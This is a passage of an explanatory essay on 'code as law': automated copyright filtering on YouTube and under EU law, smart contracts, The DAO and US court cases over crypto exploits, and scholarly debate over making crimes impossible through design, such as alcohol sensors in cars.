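If a video earns only a few pounds, disputing a claim may not be worth the uploader's time. A dispute can also put the channel at risk. YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains that a claim usually doesn't affect the uploader's account, but a copyright owner who rejects an appeal can send a formal removal request, and if that request succeeds, the channel gets a copyright strike. Pixel Envy's *YouTube's Content ID Discourages Fair Use and Controls What We See Online* quotes a paper by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that describes creators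 who give up revenue and avoid fair use rather than endanger their accounts.

Some wrongful restrictions never produce a claim, and lawful material that creators cut before posting is not counted in any statistics. Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2023), in *We Learn Through Mistakes*, interviewed people who make videos and other work for social media. Most said that they avoided or changed material before posting it because they were trying to anticipate penalties from the platforms, and many could not use the appeal process.

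Uploaders appealed 9.9 percent of the copyright removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the dispute rate for Content ID. A removal takes the video offline, so the uploader has more to gain from an appeal. The higher rate may also reflect worse claims, because anyone can use the form, and YouTube's reviewers thought that more than 6 percent of requests probably made false claims of ownership.

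Researchers can measure errors more directly by uploading works whose copyright status they know. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand private videos. They found the matching technology advanced and focused on the institutions around it. A match shows that two recordings sound alike, but not who owns the music or whether the law allows the use. In 2018, for example, the pianist James Rhodes posted a video of himself playing Bach, who died in 1750, and Facebook's automated system attributed 47 seconds of it to Sony Music.

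### Europe's limits on filters

European law both encourages platforms to filter and restricts how they do it. Under Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, large platforms are liable when users upload protected works without permission. A platform can avoid liability if it makes its best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out works that copyright owners have identified. It must also remove a work promptly when an owner reports it, and try to stop users from uploading it again. But these efforts must not prevent lawful uploads, such as quotations and parodies, and users must be able to complain about a blocked or removed upload and have a person review the decision.

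Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul platforms' duty to keep out unauthorised works, arguing that it forced them to filter uploads in advance and violated freedom of expression. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), the court agreed that large platforms could not comply without automatic filters and that filtering restricts expression. It nevertheless upheld the duty because the law included protections for users.

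The court also held that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it can't adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads, and that the law can't require a platform to block something if the platform would need to make its own legal assessment to know it was unlawful. A filter can therefore stop an exact copy of a whole film, but a two-minute parody that uses scenes from it needs human judgment. The judges didn't specify an acceptable error rate, so the ruling doesn't settle whether 9,900 wrongful blocks per million uploads would be too many.

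Germany tried to use numerical limits to help software distinguish lawful uploads from infringing ones. Its 2021 law generally presumes that a short extract is lawful if it makes up less than half of the original and the user has combined it with other material. The extract can be up to 15 seconds long for film or music, or 160 characters for text. Such an upload stays online while the platform considers any complaint, and a user who exceeds the limits can mark the upload as lawful. The limits are arbitrary, as any number would be, but a program uses them only to make a provisional decision that a person can correct.

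### Rules that people agree to ignore

A rule in a contract or a statute may have no effect if nobody wants to enforce it. If a lease forbids pets but the landlord likes the tenant's cat, the landlord can ignore the breach without amending the lease. Grimmelmann points out that many legal rules work this way because they operate only when one side takes legal action. A software rule takes effect whether or not anyone wants it to, and people can at most act to undo the result.

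A publisher might not mind if a teacher printed twelve pages of an e-book with a ten-page limit. The app would still stop at ten unless the provider issued a new licence. Suppose 1,000 teachers would each gain £3 from the two extra pages, at no cost to the publisher, but asking for a new licence would take each of them time worth £5. None would ask, and together they would miss out on £3,000. The publisher could raise the limit for everyone, but might not realise it should, because no teacher had asked.

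People sometimes benefit from a rule that they can't agree to ignore. An employer could press a lorry driver to "agree" to work beyond the legal driving hours, and a lorry that couldn't be started once the limit was reached would protect the driver from that pressure. Being able to set a rule aside by agreement is most valuable when both sides are free to say no and nobody else is harmed.

### Can coded law change?

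Courts can change how a law applies without anyone rewriting it. Britain's Rent Act allowed a person who had lived with a tenant as "wife or husband" to take over certain tenancies after the tenant died. In 2004 the country's highest court interpreted those words to include a same-sex partner. If a landlord had used a program that recognised only opposite-sex couples, it would have kept rejecting same-sex partners until somebody changed the code.

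Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, argues that the rule of law depends on legal texts being open to interpretation. Because people can read a text in more than one way, a citizen can challenge an official's interpretation, and an independent court then has to choose between them and give reasons. Code removes the ambiguity before any case arises. Hildebrandt argues that it folds enactment, interpretation and application "into one stroke", so programmers do work that a constitution divides between legislators, officials and judges.

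The chapter's subtitle, *Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past*, sums up the worry. A benefits office might use a program that stops payments to anyone whose estimated probability of fraud exceeds a threshold. Machine learning can find facts that correlate with fraud, but it learns them from past claimants, and someone still sets the threshold before the next claimant applies. Hildebrandt cites reports of a Swedish system that stopped payments to as many as 70,000 unemployed people.

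Software can be easier to change than a statute. A company can update a tax program overnight, while a legislature may take years to amend a tax law. Quick updates help when everyone knows what needs to change, but a claimant with an unusual case that the designers never considered needs someone who can override the program now. Hildebrandt argues that such claimants must be able to appeal on grounds like unreasonableness or good faith. But those grounds are standards, so the appeal brings back the vagueness that the programmers removed, along with some of the work of judging it.

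Other scholars are more hopeful about computable law. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) calls Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie's *The Legal Singularity* (2023) the most developed programme for reorganising law around computer specifications and real-time predictions. Markou, whom the book lists among its critics with Hildebrandt, denies that this reorganisation would produce a perfected legal order. Better predictions should settle many disputes if people disagree about a law only because they lack information. But when they disagree about what the law ought to achieve, predicting a court's ruling doesn't show whether it would be right.

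### What coded rules do better

Human judgment is too slow for some tasks. Spending one minute on each of Content ID's claims in 2025 would take about 42 million hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 24,500 people. Without automation, a platform of that size would have to leave most uploads unchecked or accept far fewer.

An automated system also responds to the same input in the same way every time, as Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) point out in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*. A claimant does not have to hope for a generous official, and a government can test a program on thousands of invented cases before using it on a real one. But this consistency also makes mistakes more serious, because an error in the code affects everyone in the same situation, while a careless official affects only the people they deal with.

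Hartzog and colleagues, who include the team behind the speeding experiment, criticize automated enforcement but accept that it can reduce the harm from biased officials. Some evidence comes from Chicago, where Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, found that speed-camera tickets matched the racial mix of drivers better than police stops did. On a street where half the drivers were white, white drivers received just under 50 percent of the camera tickets but accounted for less than 20 percent of police stops, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Black Chicago drivers more likely to be stopped by police*.

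Code removes an official's bias at the moment a rule is applied, but not bias in earlier decisions about where and how to apply it. A traffic camera applies the same limit to every car that passes, but officials decide which streets get one. ProPublica's *Chicago's "Race-Neutral" Traffic Cameras Ticket Black and Latino Drivers the Most* reports that Chicago's cameras ticketed Black and Latino drivers the most. The choice of streets, or the way engineers designed them, may leave some neighbourhoods with more fines even if each camera treats all drivers equally.

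Hartzog and colleagues propose that when a government automates one stage of enforcement, it should deliberately keep human judgment in another. For example, a city with red-light cameras could have an officer examine the photographs before it sends out tickets, in case a driver crossed the line to let an ambulance through. But an officer who can see the driver's face could bring back the bias that the camera had removed, so the city might do better to show the officer only the car and the road.

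## What happened when contracts were left to code alone?

Some designers of blockchain systems wanted to remove human judgment from enforcement altogether. They set out to build agreements that code would carry out automatically, without an official, a bank or a court.

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, with identical copies on many computers. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, records payments. Ethereum, which followed in 2015, also stores programs called smart contracts, which carry out a transaction automatically when its conditions are met. De Filippi and Hassan trace the idea to the computer scientist Nick Szabo in the 1990s and count the vending machine as an early example.

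### An escrow without a court

In an ordinary escrow, a third party, such as a solicitor, holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. A smart contract can do this instead. Suppose Maya wants to buy a concert ticket from Tom, a stranger, for 0.1 ether (Ethereum's currency), and the ticket is an entry on the Ethereum blockchain.

1. Tom puts an escrow program on the blockchain, where Maya can read it.
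2. Maya sends 0.1 ether to the program. Neither of them can now withdraw it except on the program's terms.
3. If Tom sends the ticket to the program before noon on Friday, the program passes the ticket to Maya and the ether to Tom in a single transaction.
4. If the deadline passes without a ticket, Maya can reclaim her ether.

Tom can't take the money and disappear, and Maya can't take the ticket and refuse to pay. Neither needs to know the other's name or be ready to sue in another country. De Filippi and Hassan see this as the technology's main attraction, because large numbers of strangers can make deals without trusting each other or a middleman. The computers in the network all run the same program, so no single company can change the result. Code also leaves less room to argue about what a clause means, although people can still disagree about what happened.

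### What the program can't check

Suppose Tom sells Maya a bicycle. The blockchain doesn't show whether it reached her door or whether the frame was cracked, so the program needs an outside source of facts, known as an oracle, such as the courier's delivery database. If the driver marks the bicycle as delivered by mistake, the program still pays Tom.

De Filippi and Hassan point out that a smart contract that depends on the physical world has to rely on a trusted intermediary, called an oracle, which brings back some of the trust the contract was meant to replace. They also think the law can still intervene here. Although a court can't give orders to a program, it can give them to the company that runs the oracle.

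Maya and Tom could instead name an arbitrator and have the program pay out when any two of the three agree. That would allow them to settle a dispute over the cracked frame, but the arbitrator would be deciding it as a judge would.

A payment made by mistake is also hard to undo. A bank can often reverse a transfer, but a blockchain network adds new entries without changing the old ones. Only someone with Tom's private key, a secret number that authorises payments, can send the ether back. If a court could find Tom, it could order him to do so. Otherwise Maya would have to persuade most of the people who run the network to make an exception for her, as a group of investors managed to do in 2016.

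### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors sent it ether in the spring of 2016 and received tokens, which let them vote on the projects it would finance. About 11,000 people put in some 12 million ether, then worth about $150 million. No manager held the money, and under the fund's terms its code took precedence over anyone's description of it.

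Investors could leave and take their share, but the code for leaving contained an error that let a person withdraw far more than they had put in. On 17 June 2016, somebody used this error to take about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million and close to a third of the fund. Five days earlier, the company behind the code had assured investors that a newly discovered type of bug did not put the fund's money at risk.

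The next day, someone who said they were the attacker published an open letter. They argued that the code was the contract and had allowed the withdrawal, so the ether was rightfully theirs, and threatened to sue anyone who took it back. Many people doubted that the letter was genuine, but its argument followed quite naturally from the fund's own terms.

The fund's code kept the withdrawn ether locked for about a month, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. Meanwhile, volunteers used the same error to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. In an informal poll that counted each unit of ether as a vote, about 87 percent favoured recovering the money, though holders of only about 5 percent of all ether took part. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether into a refund program, where investors could collect it. The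 old transactions stayed in the record, but the new software overrode their result.

A minority refused to switch and kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the ether. They objected that people had chosen a blockchain because nobody could reverse its transactions, and that a majority willing to make one exception could later make others, perhaps under government pressure. Supporters of the change thought it absurd to let a thief keep $50 million because of a programming error.

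The majority that rescued The DAO's investors had in effect provided a remedy after the event, as a court would, but without hearing both sides or following any rule about which victims qualified. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled a program that many Ethereum wallets relied on, freezing more than 500,000 ether. The owners of that ether also asked for a rescue, but they lost the vote. The DAO's investors probably benefited from having so many of Ethereum's users and developers among them.

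### "The code allowed it" in American courts

The argument in the attacker's letter has since reached the criminal courts. Prosecutors have to prove every element of the crime they charge, so the result has depended heavily on which crime they chose.

| Defendant | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Avraham Eisenberg (Mango Markets) | Commodities fraud, commodities manipulation, wire fraud | A jury convicted him on all three in April 2024. In May 2025 the judge set aside the two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud. |
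| Anton and James Peraire-Bueno | Wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, conspiracy to launder money | The jury deadlocked in November 2025. The judge acquitted them in November 2026. |
| Jonathan Spalletta (Uranium Finance) | Computer fraud, money laundering | A jury convicted him in October 2026. |
| Roman Storm (Tornado Cash) | Conspiracies to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business | In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the licensing charge and deadlocked on the other two. |

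Mango Markets was a trading platform that let users borrow against the cryptocurrency in their accounts. In October 2022 a trader named Eisenberg placed a large bet on the platform that the price of Mango's token would rise, then bought enough of the token on outside exchanges to push its price up more than tenfold. Mango's program took its prices from outside exchanges through a data feed called an oracle, so it counted his paper profit as collateral and let him withdraw about $110 million that other users had deposited. He said publicly that he had used the platform as its designers intended, and returned about $67 million in a deal with Mango's members.

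The judge threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in New York, while Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. That part of the ruling did not settle whether his trades were lawful, and prosecutors can normally bring such charges again in the right district. Only the wire fraud ruling concerned the code. Wire fraud requires a lie about something that matters, and the judge found no evidence that Eisenberg had told one, because Mango's program lent automatically to anyone with enough collateral and the platform had no rule against what he did.

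The Peraire-Bueno brothers took their money from other traders' bots. These bots carried out "sandwich attacks" on ordinary users, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026). A bot that spots someone's pending order buys first, which drives up the price, and sells as soon as the order goes through. An order that should have cost £100 might cost £103, and the bot's owner keeps most of the difference.

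In April 2023 the brothers tricked the bots and made about $25 million in 12 seconds. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, they exploited a bug in MEV-Boost, software used by most of Ethereum's validators, the participants who check new transactions before adding them to the blockchain. The jury heard three weeks of evidence but could not agree on a verdict, and 凤凰网 reports that some jurors wept during the deliberations. The deadlock settled no legal question, so the case did not produce a ruling about code for another year.

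Judge Jessica Clarke then found that the brothers had made no material misrepresentation. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She accepted that the scheme might have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but held that this was not fraud. She compared the case to Eisenberg's, and expressly left open whether the brothers had behaved morally or committed a crime that prosecutors had not charged. *Code is Law* also lists a fourth charge against the brothers, conspiracy to receive stolen property.

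The acquittal is final because the Supreme Court held in 1977 that the government can't appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has deadlocked. Toon reports that crypto lawyers welcomed the result. One of them, Peter Van Valkenburgh of the advocacy group Coin Center, had worried that the prosecution's theory would let the government impose "its own code of conduct" on validators.

Prosecutors did better when they charged computer fraud, which doesn't depend on a lie in the same way. *Maryland Man Charged With Defrauding Crypto Exchange Of Over $50 Million*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that in April 2021 Spalletta used errors in the smart contracts of Uranium Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange, to take about $1.4 million. Later that month, it alleges, he took another $53.3 million, and the exchange shut down. After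 the first withdrawal, he wrote to someone, "There was a bug in a smart contract, and I exploited it."

The defendant's lawyers argued that the exchange had not suffered "damage". Law360's *Uranium Heist Didn't 'Damage' Crypto Exchange, Jury Hears* connects this argument to the central charge of computer fraud. They also disputed "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that the jury convicted him after about two hours. The charges carry maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years.

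Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict sets no precedent on when using a faulty program becomes a crime. But it matters to anyone who hopes to rely on the Peraire-Bueno ruling, because Spalletta, like the brothers, took money by exploiting a bug.

Roman Storm helped create Tornado Cash, a set of programs that pool many people's deposits so that outsiders can't easily match a withdrawal to a deposit. Some users wanted privacy, while others, including North Korean hackers, wanted to hide stolen money. Prosecutors say Spalletta used Tornado Cash too. Storm's case was different because nobody accused him of draining a smart contract. He argued in his defence that he had written software and did not control what strangers did with it.

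The jury convicted Storm only of conspiring to run a money-transmitting business without a licence, which carries up to five years in prison. The conviction concerned his own role rather than what the code let its users do. In September 2025 he asked the judge to overturn it. Because the jury deadlocked on the other two charges, prosecutors could seek a second trial on them.

In a separate civil case, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the US Treasury could not sanction the Tornado Cash programs that nobody could alter any longer. The sanctions law covered property, and the court reasoned that nobody can own a program that nobody can control. The Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025.

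### Is code a source of law?

None of the rulings in these cases held that code replaces law. Byrne's *In DeFi, code is not law; code is a source of law* uses a garden party as an analogy. A host may legally throw out an uninvited guest, but that doesn't make the host a lawgiver. Similarly, people who write or use a smart contract remain subject to the law wherever a court can reach them.

Byrne, a technology lawyer, nevertheless thinks that code has begun to influence what courts decide. He cites a 2023 French ruling that excused a man who had exploited the platform Platypus Finance, while American prosecutors were treating similar conduct at Mango Markets as a serious crime. The later American rulings fit his view fairly well. Both judges applied an ordinary fraud statute, but it helped the defendants that the platforms ran automatically and had no written rules. A platform could deprive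 the next defendant of that argument by publishing terms of use that forbid manipulation, but it would then be relying on written rules and courts again.

### Mistake, fraud and duress

De Filippi and Hassan list several grounds on which a court can refuse to enforce a contract, including coercion, undue influence and terms so unfair that no court should uphold them. These protections rarely appear in the text of a contract, because judges supply them. A smart contract that works technically will run whether or not a court would consider it valid. If a robber forced Maya to send ether to the escrow, the program would process the payment like any other.

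In *Contracts Ex Machina* (2017), the legal scholars Kevin Werbach and Nicolas Cornell argue that contract law exists mainly to resolve grievances after something has gone wrong, not to guarantee that people perform. If so, a program that guarantees performance can't replace contract law, however well it works. For example, guaranteed payment doesn't help a buyer whom the seller has lied to.

Courts can also struggle with mistakes. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore exchange Quoine caused automated programs to trade ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and the trading firm that had profited sued. Quoine got to argue its case before judges who gave reasons for their decision, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that it had broken its contract. No human had known about the trades as they happened, so most of the judges asked what the firm's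 programmer had known when writing the software. They found no sign that he had expected anyone to trade at such prices by mistake.

Programmers can build in some protection, such as a delay on large withdrawals, which The DAO had, or a switch that pauses the program when something looks wrong. These give someone time or power to intervene, so users have to trust whoever holds the switch not to freeze an honest payment or steal the money. An escrow for a concert ticket can probably do without a switch. I think the case for one is strong in a fund with 11,000 investors, who would otherwise depend on the code having no serious errors.

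### Where the experts' gain comes from

When an expert gets past the copy protection on a film, the viewers who can't are no worse off. But a smart contract holds its users' own money. If 1,000 people each put £1,000 into a fund, and one of them finds an error in the code and withdraws an extra £300,000, the other 999 lose about £300 each, even though they followed every rule.

The code of a smart contract is public, so anyone can inspect it before investing, as defenders of these contracts point out. But few people can find an error that the fund's own programmers missed. Everyone else has to rely on the reputation of the programmers or of a firm that has checked their work, a form of trust that the technology was supposed to make unnecessary.

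The gap in skill therefore moves money from ordinary users to experts, and sometimes from one expert to a better one. The bots in the Peraire-Bueno case had been taking small sums from people who didn't know how to protect their orders. The brothers emptied the bots' accounts and kept the money.

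## Should people keep the ability to break a rule?

The designers of smart contracts tried to make agreements that nobody could break, but they often failed because of errors in their programs. Some legal scholars would object even to a barrier that nobody could get around and that never stopped a lawful act, because they think people should remain able to break at least some rules.

A car that doesn't move if its driver is drunk is a good test of this view. In 2008 the American road-safety regulator and the car industry began a five-year, $10 million programme to develop an alcohol sensor for ordinary cars. The sensor measures alcohol in the air the driver breathes out, or through the driver's skin, without the mouthpiece used in the interlocks that courts impose on convicted drivers.

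In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), the American law professor Rich asks what would follow if the government required the sensor in every new car. Rich calls such a requirement an "impossibility structure", a government measure that aims to make a crime practically impossible for everyone. Window bars that a homeowner chooses to install don't count, because the government did not require them. A red-light camera doesn't count either, because a driver can still run the light and pay the fine.

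A court-ordered interlock also falls outside the definition, because it restricts one convicted person. The conviction justifies the restriction. A sensor in every car would restrict millions of people who have done nothing wrong, so the government would need another justification.

### Does a person who can't do wrong still choose to do right?

The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for design that makes an act impossible instead of forbidding it. Brownsword (2015) predicted in *In the year 2061* that by then such design would be an important way of controlling behaviour, alongside legal, moral and social norms.

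*Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) discusses Brownsword's example of golf carts. A club can forbid its members to drive off the path and punish those who do, or it can buy carts that use satellite positioning to stay on the path whatever the driver does. Under the rule, members choose whether to stay on the path, and one may do so out of consideration for other players and another for fear of the penalty. The new carts remove that choice.

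Brownsword objects that this bypasses people's practical reason, their ability to weigh reasons and act on them. A community may want its members to do the right thing because they see that it is right. If the club's design makes it impossible to break the rule, a considerate member and a selfish one behave identically, and neither practises being considerate.

Rich raises a similar worry in a newspaper column, *When preventing crime stunts moral growth*. Rich's longer article connects it with what criminal courts teach. When a court punishes a drunk driver, it tells the driver and everyone else that the act was wrong. The more offences a barrier prevents, the fewer chances courts have to send that message, and if nobody can commit the offence, nobody hears it.

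Drivers might also become less careful. Today, someone who has drunk two glasses of wine and isn't sure whether she is over the limit would probably not drive, for fear of breaking the law. With a sensor, she could press the button and see whether the car would start. Rich uses such a case to show that a failed attempt would no longer prove bad intentions. The case also suggests that she might stop judging for herself, which would matter if she borrowed an old car without a sensor.

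The best reply is that the driver's freedom to choose puts other people at risk. Accidents involving drunk drivers killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths. A pedestrian's interest in staying alive surely matters more than a driver's opportunity to make a good decision. The driver also keeps many other moral choices, such as whether to read messages at the wheel or drive after taking other drugs. Courts can still punish those offences and teach people that reckless driving is wrong.

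This reply is much weaker when the only person at risk is the one making the choice. A driver without a seat belt, for example, mainly endangers himself, so there is no pedestrian's safety to weigh against his freedom. In the 1970s the American regulator briefly required new cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until the driver had fastened the seat belt. People complained of "Big Brotherism", and Congress forbade the regulator to require it.

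The reply also covers only one barrier at a time. Although each sensor removes just one choice, a person whose car, phone and workplace all ruled out misconduct would have few occasions left to practise good judgment. Rich fears that if the alcohol sensor worked without much inconvenience, people might examine the next proposal less carefully.

### Would Prohibition have ended if nobody could drink?

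Disobedience can also show that a law is bad. Calo, in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, gives the example of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol that began in 1920. President Hoover appointed a commission to find out why it wasn't working. The commission concluded that even a historic effort by the police could not stop everyone from drinking, and that many people would not comply. Its 1931 report did not recommend repeal, but Prohibition was repealed two years later.

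A few years later, a doctor at a chemical plant learned that alcohol was making some workers ill. They had been in contact with disulfiram, a chemical that dissolves in water and is now prescribed by doctors to people trying to stop drinking. Calo wonders whether federal agents would have put it in the water supply of Chicago or Los Angeles if they had known about it during Prohibition. He thinks they probably wouldn't have, because enforcing a law that way would not have occurred to them at the time.

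But if they had, legislators would have lost much of the evidence that the ban had failed. Few people would have opened illegal bars, and a commission might have reported that Americans had given up drinking.

The internet scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls enforcement of this kind "perfect enforcement" and worries that it may lock in mistakes, dampen creativity and upset the balance of power between a government and its citizens. Calo takes up this warning and adds that people cannot practise civil disobedience when breaking the rule is impossible. Rosa Parks would never have reached the front of the bus. Henry David Thoreau, who went to jail for refusing to pay a tax, would have had it deducted from his pay.

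American courts have struck down several unjust laws only after somebody broke them. Rich gives three examples from the Supreme Court:

- In 1967 it overturned Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, after the state had convicted Mildred and Richard Loving of breaking it.
- In 1989 it overturned a Texas ban on burning the flag, after the state had convicted Gregory Lee Johnson.
- In 2003 it overturned a Texas ban on private homosexual conduct, after the state had convicted John Lawrence and Tyrone Garner.

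Loose enforcement can also make a doubtful law tolerable. Rich suggests that people accept some criminal laws on the understanding that the police will not enforce them every time. Some American states have banned red-light cameras, which critics consider too effective to be fair. Cameras still leave drivers a small chance of getting away with running a red light, and a barrier would remove even that chance.

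Supporters of barriers can answer that a legislature can repeal a coded rule like any other. Congress soon got rid of the seat-belt device, for example, which affected every buyer of a new car. If the government had instead threatened a fine that the police seldom imposed, most drivers could have ignored the law and nobody would have bothered to campaign against it. Perfect enforcement may therefore speed up the repeal of an unpopular law.

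People can also challenge a law in court without breaking it first. In 1948, nineteen years before the Lovings won their case, California's highest court struck down that state's ban on interracial marriage. The couple in that case had sued after a county clerk refused them a marriage licence. Someone blocked by a machine could also sue, provided a court is willing to hear the case.

But both replies depend on conditions that barriers often fail to meet. A legislature is likely to respond quickly when a barrier annoys most voters, as the seat-belt device did. It has less reason to act when a law burdens a small or despised group, and those were the people who needed the Supreme Court in Rich's examples. The California couple also knew that an official had refused them and why, whereas someone who doesn't realise a barrier has removed an option won't know to challenge it in court.

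### What about emergencies?

Breaking a rule is sometimes right. For example, a ship's captain may have to enter a forbidden port to escape a storm. Afterwards, a prosecutor can decide not to bring charges, or a court can accept the defence of necessity, which excuses a person who broke the law to avoid a greater harm.

Making a rule impossible to break can cause more harm than letting someone break it. Rich imagines a man who has drunk too much when his pregnant wife goes into labour, and nobody else is there to drive. The risk from his driving may be smaller than the risk to her and the baby from a delay.

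The obvious remedy is an override that the car records and an official later reviews. The man could press a button, drive to the hospital and explain himself the next day. The barrier would then become a form of enforcement after the fact, but with a great advantage over ordinary policing. The authorities would learn of nearly every breach, so even a moderate fine could produce a high expected penalty.

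Rich rejects an override that would alert the police as soon as a driver used it. Alcohol impairs judgment, so drunk people would press the button when they shouldn't, and the police would have to chase them. A sober driver whose sensor had failed would face an unpleasant roadside encounter with the police, perhaps worse than being unable to drive. Elsewhere in the article he is less certain, and says only that legislators must take the risk of abuse into account. He also notes that having no override could give a man whose wife was about to give birth a reason to stay sober.

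Whether people should keep an override depends on how many of its uses are genuine. Suppose drivers use it 1,000 times a year. Twenty of those uses are in real emergencies, and each avoids harm worth $50,000, for a total benefit of $1 million. The other 980 are by drunk drivers and do $1,500 of harm each on average, mostly through the risk of a crash. That adds up to $1.47 million, so the override does more harm than good. If the certainty of a review deterred half of the drunk drivers' uses, the harm would fall to $735,000 and the override would be worth having.

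Drunk people weigh penalties badly, so a review may not deter half of them. An override is better suited to speed limiters, because most drivers who want to speed are sober and can consider whether they could justify it. Washington state's plan to let repeat speeders override their limiters three times a month is a partial version of this, but a monthly allowance doesn't distinguish an emergency from impatience.

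### Rich's answer

*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* sets out the benefits and drawbacks that legislators should compare, rather than giving one answer for every crime. Rich then applies this comparison to drunk driving.

Besides saving lives, a working sensor would spare the state the cost of arrests, trials and prisons, and spare offenders and their families the consequences of a conviction. The police would no longer need checkpoints, where they stop many innocent drivers to catch a few drunk ones. Police may choose to set up checkpoints in poor neighbourhoods, whereas the sensor would treat all drivers alike.

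One drawback, Rich warns, is that near-perfect prevention could weaken enforcement against the remaining offenders. If drunk driving became rare, the police might move officers to other work. The people who still managed to drive drunk would probably be the most determined offenders, and they would then face little risk of punishment. Drunk driving would therefore have to remain a crime, and the police would have to concentrate on those offenders.

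Rich calls drunk driving "low hanging fruit" for prevention. The offence requires a machine, the law essentially defines it by a measurement, and the harm is severe. Even so, he finds a "tangle" of legal and practical problems, and expects more as governments try to prevent other crimes.

Rich drew a firmer line in a newspaper article. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes him as saying that perfect prevention is permissible for strict-liability crimes, where a prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the defendant intended, and may be good policy if governments carry it out properly. For most other offences, he considers the threat to freedom too great. He writes that people have no right to commit crimes, but that perfect prevention "threatens our right to be free in our thoughts".

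The distinction makes sense for a crime such as theft. A man who takes someone else's umbrella from a stand is a thief if he knows it belongs to someone else, but not if he thinks it is his own. A machine that stopped only thieves would have to detect or change what people were thinking. Rich's longer article mentions drugs that might one day suppress antisocial desires, and he understandably regards a law requiring everyone to take one as extremely intrusive.

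But the distinction is less clear for barriers that check permission instead of intention. An engine immobiliser prevents theft by checking for the right key, and reveals nothing about the driver's intentions. It also protects the car's owner without restricting them. Rich's objection is therefore a strong one against controlling potential offenders, but it hardly applies to a good lock.

### Is a barrier a rule at all?

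Legal philosophers disagree about whether a barrier sets a norm, meaning a standard for what people ought to do. If it does, people can ask whether the norm is fair and who had the authority to set it, as they would with a law.

Hildebrandt thinks technology can have a normative force of its own, which she calls "technological normativity". A device has this force when it invites or enforces some kinds of behaviour and inhibits or rules out others, even if nobody intended the effect. She calls a car that beeps when the driver speeds regulative, because the driver can ignore the beep, and a car that can't exceed the limit constitutive, because the limit has become part of driving that car.

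Brownsword (2019) argues in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* that the second car does not set a norm, because norms always concern what people "ought" to do, while the hardest technical measures concern only what they "can" and "cannot" do. A golfer in the new cart has no instruction to follow or defy. Brownsword sees this as a reason to widen the study of law to every tool that regulators use, not just rules.

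Lucy, in *The Death of Law*, predicts that technological management will displace law as we know it. Lucy expects us to lose modern law's way of judging people, which treats everyone as the same kind of abstract person, holds them all to general standards and accepts only a few excuses. A court that tries a driver for causing a crash asks whether he drove as a competent driver would, and doesn't excuse him for having slept badly. If a speed limiter prevents him from speeding, there is no speeding for a court to judge. Lucy thinks governments will find the promised gains in safety very hard to resist.

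Ződi and Bódig accept part of Brownsword's argument. In their account, a norm guides people only if they could disobey it, so a barrier sets no norm for the person it stops. The norm still exists, but it now applies to other people. At the golf club, players used to have to follow a rule about where to drive. Now whoever programs the carts has to follow a rule about where to let them go, and the players feel its effect without having to follow it themselves.

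They also reject Hildebrandt's idea of norms that nobody issued, because it leaves out the intentions and duties of designers. Acorroni (2025), in *From codex to code*, defends the idea. She points out that lawyers already accept norms that no legislature enacted, such as customary international law, which grows out of what states do. But states that follow a custom believe they are obliged to, whereas a car that stops accelerating at 50 km/h limits the driver's speed whatever the driver believes.

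Ződi and Bódig consider Lucy's prediction premature and think he and Brownsword overstate how new this is. Lucy and Brownsword compare code with the law of crimes, contracts and accidents, which mostly tells people what not to do and lets courts settle the details later. But modern states have long had another kind of law that prescribes conduct step by step. Britain passed an early law to protect factory apprentices in 1802, and detailed safety and environmental rules multiplied in the 1960s and 1970s. A law requiring a particular fire alarm in every building already leaves owners little to decide. A technical system that makes disobedience impossible goes only somewhat further.

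Law also keeps some control over code, since courts and legislatures decide who owns a system and what its owner must do. Ződi and Bódig are less confident about law's control over online platforms, where companies write most of the rules and users barely encounter the state. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions and handle complaints, but lets them decide much of what users may say.

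The dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, but Ződi and Bódig's answer has a practical use. When an alcohol sensor stops a car, people can ask the carmaker why it stopped a sober driver, or ask the regulator why it chose that limit. Asking whether the driver obeyed would be pointless, since the driver had no choice.

### Tests for code before its release

Hildebrandt and Diver both want safeguards in the design. Hildebrandt calls hers "legal protection by design", which includes building systems so that the people they affect can contest what the systems do. This differs from designing a system to make everyone comply. A car that refuses to start for a drunk driver secures compliance, but drivers also need protection in case the car wrongly detects that they are drunk.

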